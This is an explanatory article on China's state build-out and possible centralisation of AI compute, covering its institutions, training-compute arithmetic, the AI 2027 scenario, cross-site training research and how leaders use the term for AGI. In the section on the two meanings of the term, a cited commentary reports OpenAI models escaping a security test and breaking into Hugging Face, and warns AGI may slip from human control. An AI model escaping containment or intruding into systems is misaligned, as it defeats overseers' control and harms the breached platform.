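# Chinese state centralisation of AI compute, and whether China has a national AGI project

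## The question and the institutions involved

The Chinese government treats computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) as national infrastructure. The 15th Five-Year Plan, the economic programme Beijing released in March 2026, devotes a full chapter to it (VandeHei, 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*). Provinces, cities and state companies have built data centres across the country, and the central government plans to connect them into a national computing network that users can draw capacity from.

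China's aims in centralising AI compute are disputed. One view, common in Washington, is that Beijing is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, and is concentrating its scarce AI chips on that goal. Another is that it is pursuing an industrial policy to get ordinary AI into factories, hospitals and offices. Official wording does not settle the question, because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean just general-purpose AI.

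### What compute is and why frontier models need so much

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, specialised chips for AI arithmetic such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. Chinese sources often call them "cards". The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion of these per second, roughly the peak speed of a single H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training. One EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS. Because a country's stock mixes many kinds of chip, analysts often convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed.

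Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The developer feeds text through the model in small pieces called tokens and, after each batch, nudges the parameters so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. A standard rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter per token:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^26 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above this level to the government (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). At 40% of its peak speed, one H100 chip would need almost 8,000 years to complete the training, while 30,000 chips would need a little over three months.

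Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes about two operations per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 10^15 FLOP, or one second of an H100 at full speed. But ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and the chips serving them cannot also be used to train the next model.

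The two kinds of work also differ in where they can run. User requests are independent of one another, so a company can spread them over many sites. In a training run, thousands of chips must constantly exchange results to stay in step. This requires very fast links, which are far easier to provide within one site. Products like Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD exist for this reason. It links up to 8,192 of the company's Ascend 950 chips into one logical machine, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). A hundred small data centres can therefore hold as many chips as one big cluster and still be a poor place to train a frontier model (one at or near the best general capability of its time).

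Frontier development is expensive because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* bases much of its argument on this relationship. Pre-training, the first long pass over text, uses only part of a developer's compute. Developers also run many experiments, and then train the model further on coding, mathematics and other tasks (post-training). Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. Post-training's share rises from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's falls from 67% to 7%. A developer at the frontier therefore needs a large stock of chips all year round, and borrowing a cluster for one three-month run would not be enough.

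### Building, coordinating and centralising

In public debate, people often conflate three claims about Chinese compute: that the state builds it, that the state coordinates it, and that the state centralises it for AGI. Building means paying for data centres and filling them with accelerators. Coordinating means linking, monitoring and scheduling data centres that keep their separate owners and users. Centralising means giving one developer or programme the use of a large share of the country's accelerators.

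A state can build and coordinate compute without centralising it. Suppose a country has 100,000 accelerators. Provincial governments have paid for half of them, in ten data centres of 5,000 chips each, and private cloud companies own the rest. A national agency connects the ten public sites, so that a university or carmaker that finds no free capacity in its own city can rent idle chips in another. The country's biggest AI company still has only 15,000 chips, including those it rents, and four rivals bid against it for the next batch. To centralise compute, the government would have to give something like 60,000 of the 100,000 chips to a single developer and turn other users away.

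In principle, a state can centralise compute that it neither built nor owns, so data centre construction is weak evidence of whether it is doing so. Hastings-Woodhouse, who analyses a scenario in which the US government takes over AGI development, notes that the Defense Production Act gives the president authority to control the distribution of essential materials and services. The government might use the act to monopolise the necessary computing resources, so that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model, while the AI companies stayed formally private. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible.

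Centralising compute is also distinct from pursuing AGI. A government could concentrate chips on weapons research or surveillance without having an AGI project. It could also pay five competing companies to pursue AGI, each with its own chips, which would be a national AGI effort without centralised compute.

### Who decides what in China

The Communist Party outranks the government and makes the biggest decisions. The Politburo, a body of senior officials, leads the party, and its Standing Committee, headed by Xi Jinping, ranks above the rest of the Politburo. The Standing Committee's sixth-ranked member, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for science and technology, according to The Wire China. He is also executive vice-premier and director of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in 2023 to steer science policy across the ministries.

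If China launched a national AGI project, the order would most likely come from this level, and it might not be announced. Ding's post at the commission became public through a news agency report on a speech he gave to scientists, according to William Zheng's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. The party has not published a full list of the commission's other members. *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*, from the University of California institute IGCC, infers from what individual ministries have let slip that minister-level officials from the main science and technology ministries sit on it.

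The consultancy Trivium China (2026) reported that Ding toured data centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia in May 2026 to check progress on the national computing network. It also reported that state television broadcast footage of him at Huawei's normally secretive chip laboratory that month. He is probably the closest China has to a single official responsible for both compute and chips. But Chinese leaders often make inspection tours, which are a better guide to their priorities than to who gets the chips.

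The State Council, China's cabinet, sits below the party bodies and runs the ministries. The most important of these for compute is the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the macroeconomic planner, which Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes as arguably the most powerful ministerial-level department. Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that after ChatGPT's debut, the top leadership gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries. Beijing never made that role public, and he finds it unclear how the coordination works or how effective it is.

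The other agencies hold narrower pieces:

- The National Data Administration (NDA), which answers to the NDRC, has charge of data policy and much of the work on the national computing network. In June 2026 it published a draft plan to enlarge the supply of AI training data, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *With a global AI data shortage looming, China boosts its own supply* (2026).
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the chip, electronics and telecoms industries.
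- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data security, including what AI services may offer the public.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology houses the office of Ding's commission and, by Sheehan's account, now concentrates on strategic planning and reform of the research system.

Several of these agencies usually issue important policies together. MIIT, for example, issued its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) jointly with seven other bodies, including the NDRC, CAC and NDA. This shows that no single agency is in charge of all routine AI policy. It does not rule out strong direction from the top, or a secret programme, which would be unlikely to appear on a ministry's website.

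Provincial and city governments do much of the spending. They provide land, arrange electricity, offer subsidies and often invest in data centres, partly to attract AI companies to their own territory. Chinese technology policy has long worked this way. The national AI plan of 2017, which was modelled on the earlier success with 5G, drew in ministries, research institutions, local governments and private firms, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Local enthusiasm leads to a great deal of construction, but it also spreads chips across many places and owners, when a single large project would benefit from having them together. The three state-owned telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom (the state carriers), own the long-distance fibre between data centres and operate many data centres of their own.

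Private companies, rather than any of these bodies, train China's leading models. They include large technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. These firms compete with one another for customers, staff and chips. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Any Chinese AGI project would have to either work through these companies or take their staff and chips.

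### Why the question matters abroad

In its first recommendation, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* called on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All twelve members of the commission, an advisory body that dates from 2000, voted to approve the report. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The report recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority in US defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders first.

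Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover and that the method "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies". So even the American proposal was looser than its name suggests, since contracts with several companies would amount to a national AGI programme but would not by themselves centralise compute. The DX rating comes closer to centralising it, because it would give the programme priority over other chip buyers.

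The recommendation names American leadership in AGI as its goal and does not describe a Chinese AGI programme, but its urgency depends on there being a rival. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that this rival was largely imaginary. They saw no sign of major investment in a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, and they accused US companies of using the threat of one to fend off regulation.

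By 2026 the same belief had entered the debate over whether to slow AI down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, "CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". Qian quotes this sentence at the start of her essay. She thinks much of the alarm comes from mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, and resources for usable capability.

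As of late 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly six to eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14. CAISI (2026), an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that Zhipu model, released in June 2026, with an American model released in December 2025, a lag of six months. The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that it could reach nine months, because Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips abroad and American companies were making it harder to train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

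Some reports give a much smaller gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. These are differences in score, and they depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school-level mathematics competition problems, where the American GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Months are a better measure for a question about a race, but they are also incomplete because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for a while. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

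ChinaTalk also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that links the American lead to compute. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead, but Chinese companies recover about half of that through distillation. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months. By the same rough conversion, a government that pooled the chips of five equally large companies would move one developer forward by about seven and a half months, close to the whole current gap, without any new chips. This assumes that a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips in scattered data centres would work as one system, which is optimistic.

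## What a centralised AGI project would require

The most detailed published account of a Chinese AGI project is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors. It follows the AI race month by month until superhuman AI arrives. The scenario gives dates, shares of compute and chip counts for China's side of the race, so readers can compare it with actual events even if they find the plot far-fetched.

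### China in *AI 2027*

In the story, China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, or 3 million H100-equivalents. Its leading AI company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American one. The General Secretary has long preferred manufacturing to software, but hawks in the party warn him that he can no longer ignore the AI race, and he starts to nationalise AI research. In the full text, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI companies first have to share information with one another. Over the next year, their best researchers join a collective under DeepCent that pools algorithms, data and compute. The government sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station, with a vast new data centre and guarded housing for researchers.

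| Date in the story | Existing compute | New chips | Size of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Almost 50% works for the collective | Over 80% go to the zone | Power in place, chips still to come |
| End of 2026 | – | Over 90% go to the zone | – |
| February 2027 | 40% is in the zone | – | 2 million H100-equivalents, 2 gigawatts |
| Later in 2027 | 60% is in the zone, and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere | Close to 100% go to the zone | 5 million H100-equivalents, 4 gigawatts |

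The government centralises the use of China's AI chips well before it brings them together. In mid-2026 almost half of the country's compute is used for the collective's work, but most of it stays where it is. At first the companies share only ideas. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide the work between their data centres, so that one might pre-train a model while another runs experiments. The zone fills up later, as new chips arrive.

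In the scenario, half the country's compute stays outside the project at first, even with the General Secretary fully committed. According to the footnotes, much of it is being used to run the economy, especially the recommendation systems of internet companies, and much of it sits in small clusters far apart. Some new chips also go elsewhere because other buyers had already secured large orders.

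AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding moved back to 2029, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland moved back to the early 2030s. The paper covers only the predictions for 2025, so the chapter on China has not yet been graded.

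In *AI 2027*, China's nationalisation of AI research comes about 15 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 23 months, which would put the decision in early 2027. Political decisions don't have to follow the pace of technical progress, but in the scenario technical progress forces the leadership to act. If Beijing has not acted by the end of 2026, the scenario is therefore late but not refuted. *AI 2027* is evidence of what well-informed Americans think centralisation would involve, not of what Beijing has planned.

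### The precedent of the weapons programme

China has run a project of this kind before. Between the mid-1950s and 1970 it built nuclear weapons, missiles to carry them and a satellite, an effort known as "two bombs, one satellite". It is the standard example of the whole-nation system (举国体制), the practice of concentrating state, scientific and industrial resources on one strategic goal.

China's leadership decided in January 1955 to build an atomic bomb. For some years nobody was in charge of the whole programme. A defence ministry academy under the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen developed the missiles, while a separate ministry ran the uranium mines and enrichment plants and designed the bomb. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, and the next year senior officials argued over whether the country could afford to continue during a famine. In November 1962 the party created a Central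 Special Commission to take charge. Its 15 members were Premier Zhou Enlai, seven vice-premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. Together they could order almost any ministry or province to hand over people, factories and materials. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched its first satellite in April 1970.

By official Chinese accounts, China's nuclear weapons work was spread across 26 ministries and some 900 factories, institutes and universities. The commission centralised the authority to allocate scarce resources, but concentrated only a few critical steps at single sites, such as uranium enrichment at Lanzhou. Secrecy was strict. The physicist Wang Ganchang worked under a false name for 17 years, and other leading scientists stopped publishing.

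An AGI project could copy the bomb programme's commission and secrecy, but it would need chips that many others also want. Hardly anyone else in China wanted enriched uranium, so the bomb programme could take all of it without depriving others. Accelerators have thousands of other buyers, many of them private companies with customers of their own. If the government took most of the chips, many people would be worse off, and some would complain.

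### How many chips one training run needs

As of September 2025, the largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a Chinese project wanted to match it in 100 days. Its chips each have a peak speed of 0.8 PFLOPS but average 35% of that in practice, because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

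- 100 days = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds
- speed needed = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- useful speed of one chip = 0.35 × 8 × 10^14 = 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second
- chips needed = 5.8 × 10^19 ÷ (2.8 × 10^14) ≈ 207,000

The project could halve the number by taking 200 days. If it got only 25% of peak speed, it would need 289,000.

The 0.8 PFLOPS corresponds to Huawei's Ascend 910C at 16-bit precision. SemiAnalysis rates Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 of these chips, at about 300 PFLOPS, or 0.78 per chip. It estimates that the system draws about 560 kilowatts, or 1.46 kilowatts per chip including its share of networking and other equipment. At that rate, 207,000 chips would draw about 300 megawatts, and cooling and electrical losses would raise the site's total to 350 to 400 megawatts. *AI 2027* assumes 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent for the zone in February 2027,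 which would give only about 165 megawatts for the same amount of compute. Huawei's chips use considerably more electricity per calculation than the newest American ones.

The number of chips needed would be different with Huawei's newer Ascend 950, and would depend on the precision used in training. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026), a report from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, gives the 8-bit performance of a system of 1,024 of these chips as 1 EFLOPS, or about 1 PFLOPS per chip. A developer that can train in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did with its V3 model, would need about 170,000 chips. Such chips usually run at half the speed at 16 bits, which would raise the number to about 340,000. Yang also reports that the supercomputer maker Sugon exhibited a design for a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips at the conference. If those chips matched the 910C, one such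 cluster would take almost seven months to complete the training run.

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and no published estimate exists for the closed frontier models of 2026. Views on the trend differ widely. The AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that no leading company had made a training run substantially larger than that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though it called its uncertainty extremely wide. *CrossPipe* (2025), a paper on training across data centres, cites studies that found compute for leading models quadrupling every year. One year of that growth after Grok 4 would bring the run to 2 × 10^27 FLOP and the number of chips to about 830,000. The figure of 207,000 chips is therefore better treated as a minimum than as a best guess.

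Besides the main training run, a project needs chips for experiments, post-training and inference. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used more of its 2024 research compute on experiments than on the final training runs of its released models. Even a secret project with no customers would run its models all day to write code and produce training data. If the main run takes half of the project's chips while it lasts, the project needs about 414,000 chips and 600 megawatts before cooling. If the run takes a third, the project needs about 620,000 chips and 900 megawatts. The fictional zone of February 2027 is larger still, with 2 million H100-equivalents, about 12 times what the Grok 4 run would need.

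### Whether scattered sites can replace one large one

China would have trouble finding 414,000 good accelerators in one place. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a state-backed network laboratory in Nanjing, describes the country's high-end AI compute as "few, mixed and scattered" (少、杂、散). Export controls have made Nvidia's best chips scarce, and the ones that arrive are split among many channels. Chinese chipmakers pursue several incompatible designs. Local governments have spread chips across cities through their own construction projects. A government in a hurry would therefore want to know whether it could use the chips where they are.

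Distance between sites matters because they must synchronise gradients. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a complete copy of the model on different text. At every step, each copy produces a gradient, a list of proposed corrections with one entry per parameter. The sites exchange and average these gradients, then apply the same correction to every copy so that the copies remain identical. For a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes per entry, the gradient is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and takes 20 seconds to cross a link of 800 gigabits per second. If a run of 500,000 steps would take 100 days without these exchanges, each step takes about 17 seconds. If the chips sit idle during each exchange, a step takes about 37 seconds and the run takes 216 days.

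One answer is to buy more bandwidth. A single pair of optical fibres can carry tens of trillions of bits per second, so a state with its own telecom companies could cut the 20 seconds to one or two. Software can also save time by sending the first corrections while the chips are still calculating the rest. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company links its campuses across the country with billions of dollars' worth of fibre, so they function almost as if they were next door to each other.

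Adding fibre does not reduce delay. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 2,000 kilometres of fibre, and some ways of dividing a model need a response within microseconds. Zhou and colleagues classify these methods by their network requirements. Tensor parallelism, which splits a single calculation over several chips, has to stay inside one server. Data parallelism, which involves exchanging gradients, needs hundreds of gigabits per second for a cluster of a thousand chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each site a different set of the model's layers, so only intermediate results pass between sites. It needs tens of gigabits per second and tolerates delay well, so Zhou and colleagues send only this traffic over long distances. The protocol that AI clusters commonly use for fast exchanges between chips also does not naturally extend to long-distance networks, according to *ScaleAcross*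 (2026).

The other answer is to synchronise less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for a number of steps, H, before it contacts the others. It then sends the difference between the model it started with and the model it has now. A coordinator averages these differences over all the sites:

Δ = average of (parameters at the last synchronisation − parameters at this site now)

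The coordinator treats Δ as one large gradient and updates the shared model with it, adding some momentum from earlier rounds. With H = 100, the 20-second exchange happens once every hundred steps, which adds only 0.2 seconds to the average step. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so averaging them may produce a worse model than synchronising at every step would.

It is still unclear how much training across separate sites reduces a model's quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, reports quality comparable to ordinary training over a range of model sizes. In one test, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model on separate sites about as fast as on one, while ordinary data-parallel training over the same distances was more than ten times slower. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a worse result with three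 supercomputers of different designs. Communication added only 6% to the running time, but the model reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for the same training at one site. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token (28.2 is like choosing among 28 equally likely ones), so lower is better. The paper calls the value of such training today "operational rather than competitive". The model was small, and Google has far more experience with the method, so the loss may shrink with better engineering. But the experiment shows that distributed training can add little running time and still produce a worse model.

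Google's work also gives a reason to separate chips on purpose. The more chips train in lockstep, the more often a failure stops them all. The team therefore lets groups of chips proceed independently, and a central program merges updates as they arrive without waiting for slower groups. In simulations where each chip fails about once a year, a single group of 2.4 million chips does useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% when the same chips are split into 16 groups. At 150,000 chips, close to the size of the run worked out above, splitting them raises the figure from 88% to 99%. The team's real experiments used thousands of chips, but the simulations still weaken the assumption that an AGI project must have one enormous hall.

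Mixing chip types slows training and adds engineering work. If half the chips run at 1 PFLOPS and half at 0.5, and all get equal work, the fast ones wait for the slow ones and a third of the total speed is lost. Engineers can give the faster chips more of the model's layers, as Zhou and colleagues propose, but chips also differ in memory, networking and software, and each new combination needs its own tuning. *AI 2027* predicts that mixed hardware would make DeepCent's training code slower and more prone to failure. It also treats the problem as mostly a matter of effort, and in its story a stolen American AI fixes most of it within about a month. The most efficient arrangement is probably to use one type of chip at each site and mix types only between sites, since DiLoCo-type methods allow sites to run at different speeds.

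Divided ownership is the obstacle to pooling compute that a government is best placed to address. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists the problems institutions face when they train a model together: firewalls, incompatible software and the lack of any operator in control of the whole system. A party commission could order data centre owners to open their networks, install the same software and clear other users off the machines. Beijing's planned national computing network would link sites but would not by itself give anyone the power to issue such orders.

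Some parts of AI development don't need fast links between sites. During post-training, a site can generate thousands of attempts at a problem on its own and send back only the useful ones, receiving an updated copy of the model from time to time. Small experiments fit on small clusters. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, similarly states that pre-training a general base model takes a cluster of ten thousand high-end cards, while centres with a few hundred PFLOPS can run finished models or train small ones. A sensible project would do its pre-training at one to three large sites and the rest of the work at scattered ones.

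### The claim of 98% efficiency over 2,000 kilometres

In October 2026 Liu Yunjie, a leading network scientist and chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, that China should build a "high-speed rail for computing power". He argued that, because foreign controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, it should use better networks to join scattered data centres into what would amount to one supercomputer. He cited Chinese tests in which AI training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single cluster, according to a translation by Ginger River Review, a newsletter on Chinese politics. If that result held for frontier models, Beijing could centralise its compute without moving chips between sites.

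The 98% figure is Liu's own. He directs a test network that runs 55,000 kilometres through 40 cities, and Gizmodo reported that he gave the 98% figure to a state newspaper when the network opened in December 2025. He has an interest in promoting such networks because his laboratory develops the kind he wants the country to build. The figure could still be right, but no outside group appears to have confirmed it.

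Liu has talked about training a model of around 100 billion parameters. According to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025), he said this would take over 500,000 rounds of about 16 seconds each on the test network, which comes to 93 days. Without the network, each round would take 20 seconds longer, he said in remarks carried by Azernews, which would add another 116 days. It is unclear whether his team ever ran such a job from start to finish. China Daily gives neither the type nor the number of chips, and both strongly affect whether the link can keep up. A 100-billion-parameter model has a gradient a tenth the size of the trillion-parameter one, and a few hundred chips calculate slowly enough to give a long-distance link plenty of time to transfer it. With 200,000 chips on the same model, each step would finish sooner and the link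 would have less time to transfer the gradient.

The best guide to the 98% claim is the 2025 white paper by Zhou and colleagues, from Liu's own laboratory. They use pipeline parallelism and transfer data while the chips are calculating. In principle this makes 98% believable and, unlike infrequent synchronisation, does not harm the model. But they say they are not aiming at frontier pre-training. Their intended user is a company adapting an existing model of roughly ten billion parameters, which might take a few dozen cards for three days. They expect frontier developers to use no more than three sites, with the same owner and the same chips, and in the same city if possible. Ideally all the chips would be in one building. They add that other Chinese groups have announced long-distance training results with very few details.

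Liu's laboratory may have scaled up since August 2025, and the *Qiushi* article is more ambitious than the white paper. Published experiments, however, remain far from the size of a frontier run:

| Work | What it tested |
|---|---|
| *GeoPipe* (2025) | 64 Huawei Ascend chips in three data centres |
| China Telecom, as reported by Developing Telecoms | A model of 177 billion parameters on sites 500 km apart |
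| Shanghai AI Laboratory with two state carriers, as described by Zhou and colleagues | Mixed chips on sites 1,500 km apart |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* | Models of up to at least 12 billion parameters, on thousands of chips |
| *ScaleAcross* | An emulated long-distance network |

Chinese state laboratories are working on ways to train one model across several clusters with different chips. Shanghai AI Laboratory and a national laboratory at the military's National University of Defense Technology developed one such system, *Di-PS*. *Di-PS* still lists unreliable networks, mismatched hardware and unstable training as obstacles. The laboratories published the work openly, which would be unusual for a secret programme. The research makes it plausible that China could spread a large training run over a few well-connected sites, but nobody has shown that it could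 do so over dozens of local data centres with different owners and chips.

### Signs that a project would leave

Hastings-Woodhouse reserves the word "centralised" for a single AGI project under direct government control, which she places at the extreme end of state involvement. Such a project should leave several of the signs below. A looser one, in which Beijing quietly favours a company or two, might leave only the first two. Almost every sign has an innocent explanation when it appears alone, since governments back national champions, companies build huge data centres, and chip shortages happen without government direction. The combination to look for is a developer that keeps getting more chips while rivals that can pay are told to wait.

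- A lead developer. One company or laboratory would take over staff, data and model weights from the others. Beijing could keep its name out of the press, but it could not easily hide the departure of well-known researchers from rival firms, or the failure of those firms to produce new frontier models.
- Directed chip allocation. Officials would tell Huawei and other suppliers whom to serve first, or assign imported chips to a chosen user. The orders could stay secret for some time. Their effects would show in the accounts of listed companies and in the complaints of buyers, and Chinese AI firms talk to foreign journalists and investors more than nuclear engineers did in 1962.
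- Displaced users. Cloud companies would raise prices or ration access, chatbots would limit free use, and universities would lose their allocations. This is the hardest sign to hide, because a project that took half of the country's compute would affect hundreds of millions of people. A project that took only newly made chips would hurt much less at first.
- One very large site, or a few sites with a dedicated network. Satellites can see the buildings, cooling plant and substations of a site that draws several hundred megawatts. They cannot see who uses the chips, so the project could pass as a commercial data centre. A private fibre network is much easier to conceal, since the state carriers could set aside capacity in cables that already exist.
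- An earmarked budget. Hundreds of thousands of accelerators cost billions of dollars. The money would be easy to hide in the defence budget or in the investment plans of state companies, so the absence of an AGI line in the published budget means little.
- Secrecy itself. A government that feared theft or sabotage would restrict travel, stop publication and end the release of model weights. It has good reason to take charge of security, since RAND, an American research organisation, found that companies may be unable to protect their models from a determined state without government help. Beijing could hide the reasons for such a silence, but outsiders would notice the silence, as they would if China's leading laboratories all stopped publishing in the same few months.

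## What China's leaders have said about AGI

China's top leaders have seldom used the Chinese term for AGI, tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能), in public. The term puts a word for "general" or "all-purpose" in front of the ordinary word for AI. It can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which is AI that handles many kinds of task rather than only one, such as recognising faces or playing Go. Readers can tell which is meant only from the context.

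### Two meanings of 通用人工智能

Some uses of 通用人工智能 can only refer to human-level AI. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary published on the website of *Qiushi* in July 2026, discusses an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It repeats Elon Musk's warning that once 通用人工智能 arrives, AI may slip out of human control and even threaten human survival. That warning would not make sense if the term only meant a chatbot that can do several kinds of task.

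Other uses of 通用人工智能 can only refer to general-purpose AI. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a contest for innovative applications of 通用人工智能, which drew more than 120 companies. Human-level AI did not exist, so the entrants must have been applying something else, most likely language models. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, still counts the contest as a sign of provincial support for AGI.

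Many documents use 通用人工智能 to mean both human-level AI and general-purpose AI. In May 2023, Beijing's city government promised to explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能, including brain-inspired systems and AI with a robot body, which sounds like research on human-level AI. The same measures covered the use of 通用人工智能 in medicine, finance and autonomous driving. Translating the term as "AGI" throughout such a document overstates its ambition, while using "general-purpose AI" throughout understates it.

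Chinese also has a term for machines far more capable than people, "super AI" (超级人工智能). People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation with the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi, opens by contrasting people's enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 with the way they talk about super AI. The equivalent English term has recently become less clear. Donald Trump announced in September 2026 that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. A joint US-Chinese statement on "super intelligence" may therefore be about AI in general, not machines that outthink people.

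### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

The authority of a Chinese official text depends largely on who issued it. The readout of a Politburo meeting gives the agreed position of the party's top leaders. The State Council issues opinions to instruct ministries and provinces, which then publish their own plans, often with goals that exceed their funding. Party editors approve signed articles in *Qiushi* and *People's Daily*, but these articles do not bind officials.

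The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It includes 通用人工智能 in a list of basic research topics, in a phrase Jamestown translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". Jamestown treats this brief mention as the start of China's AGI policy, but says later in the same article that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that scientists should venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI, without naming AGI.

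In early 2025 ChinaTalk ran a written debate between two fictional characters, a Believer and a Skeptic, on whether China is racing towards AGI. The Skeptic notes that Beijing spent only about $300 million on its AI "megaproject" of those years, which ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

The Politburo first used the term 通用人工智能 in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, at a meeting mainly about the economy. In one sentence of the readout, it told officials to attach importance to developing the technology, create an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks. The leaders may have meant human-level AI, which would make this the point when they made it a national concern, or they may have been responding to systems like ChatGPT, as most governments did that year.

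A People's Daily article explained the sentence a couple of months later. According to ChinaTalk, the article referred directly to the meeting and distinguished specialised AI from 通用人工智能, by which it meant systems that can do many tasks. It described these systems as being at an early stage. Chinese officials rely on such articles to learn what a new phrase from the leadership requires of them, so this one is good evidence of what the Politburo meant. It isn't conclusive because, as the Believer points out, people were constantly discussing human-level AI that spring, and the leaders had probably heard about it.

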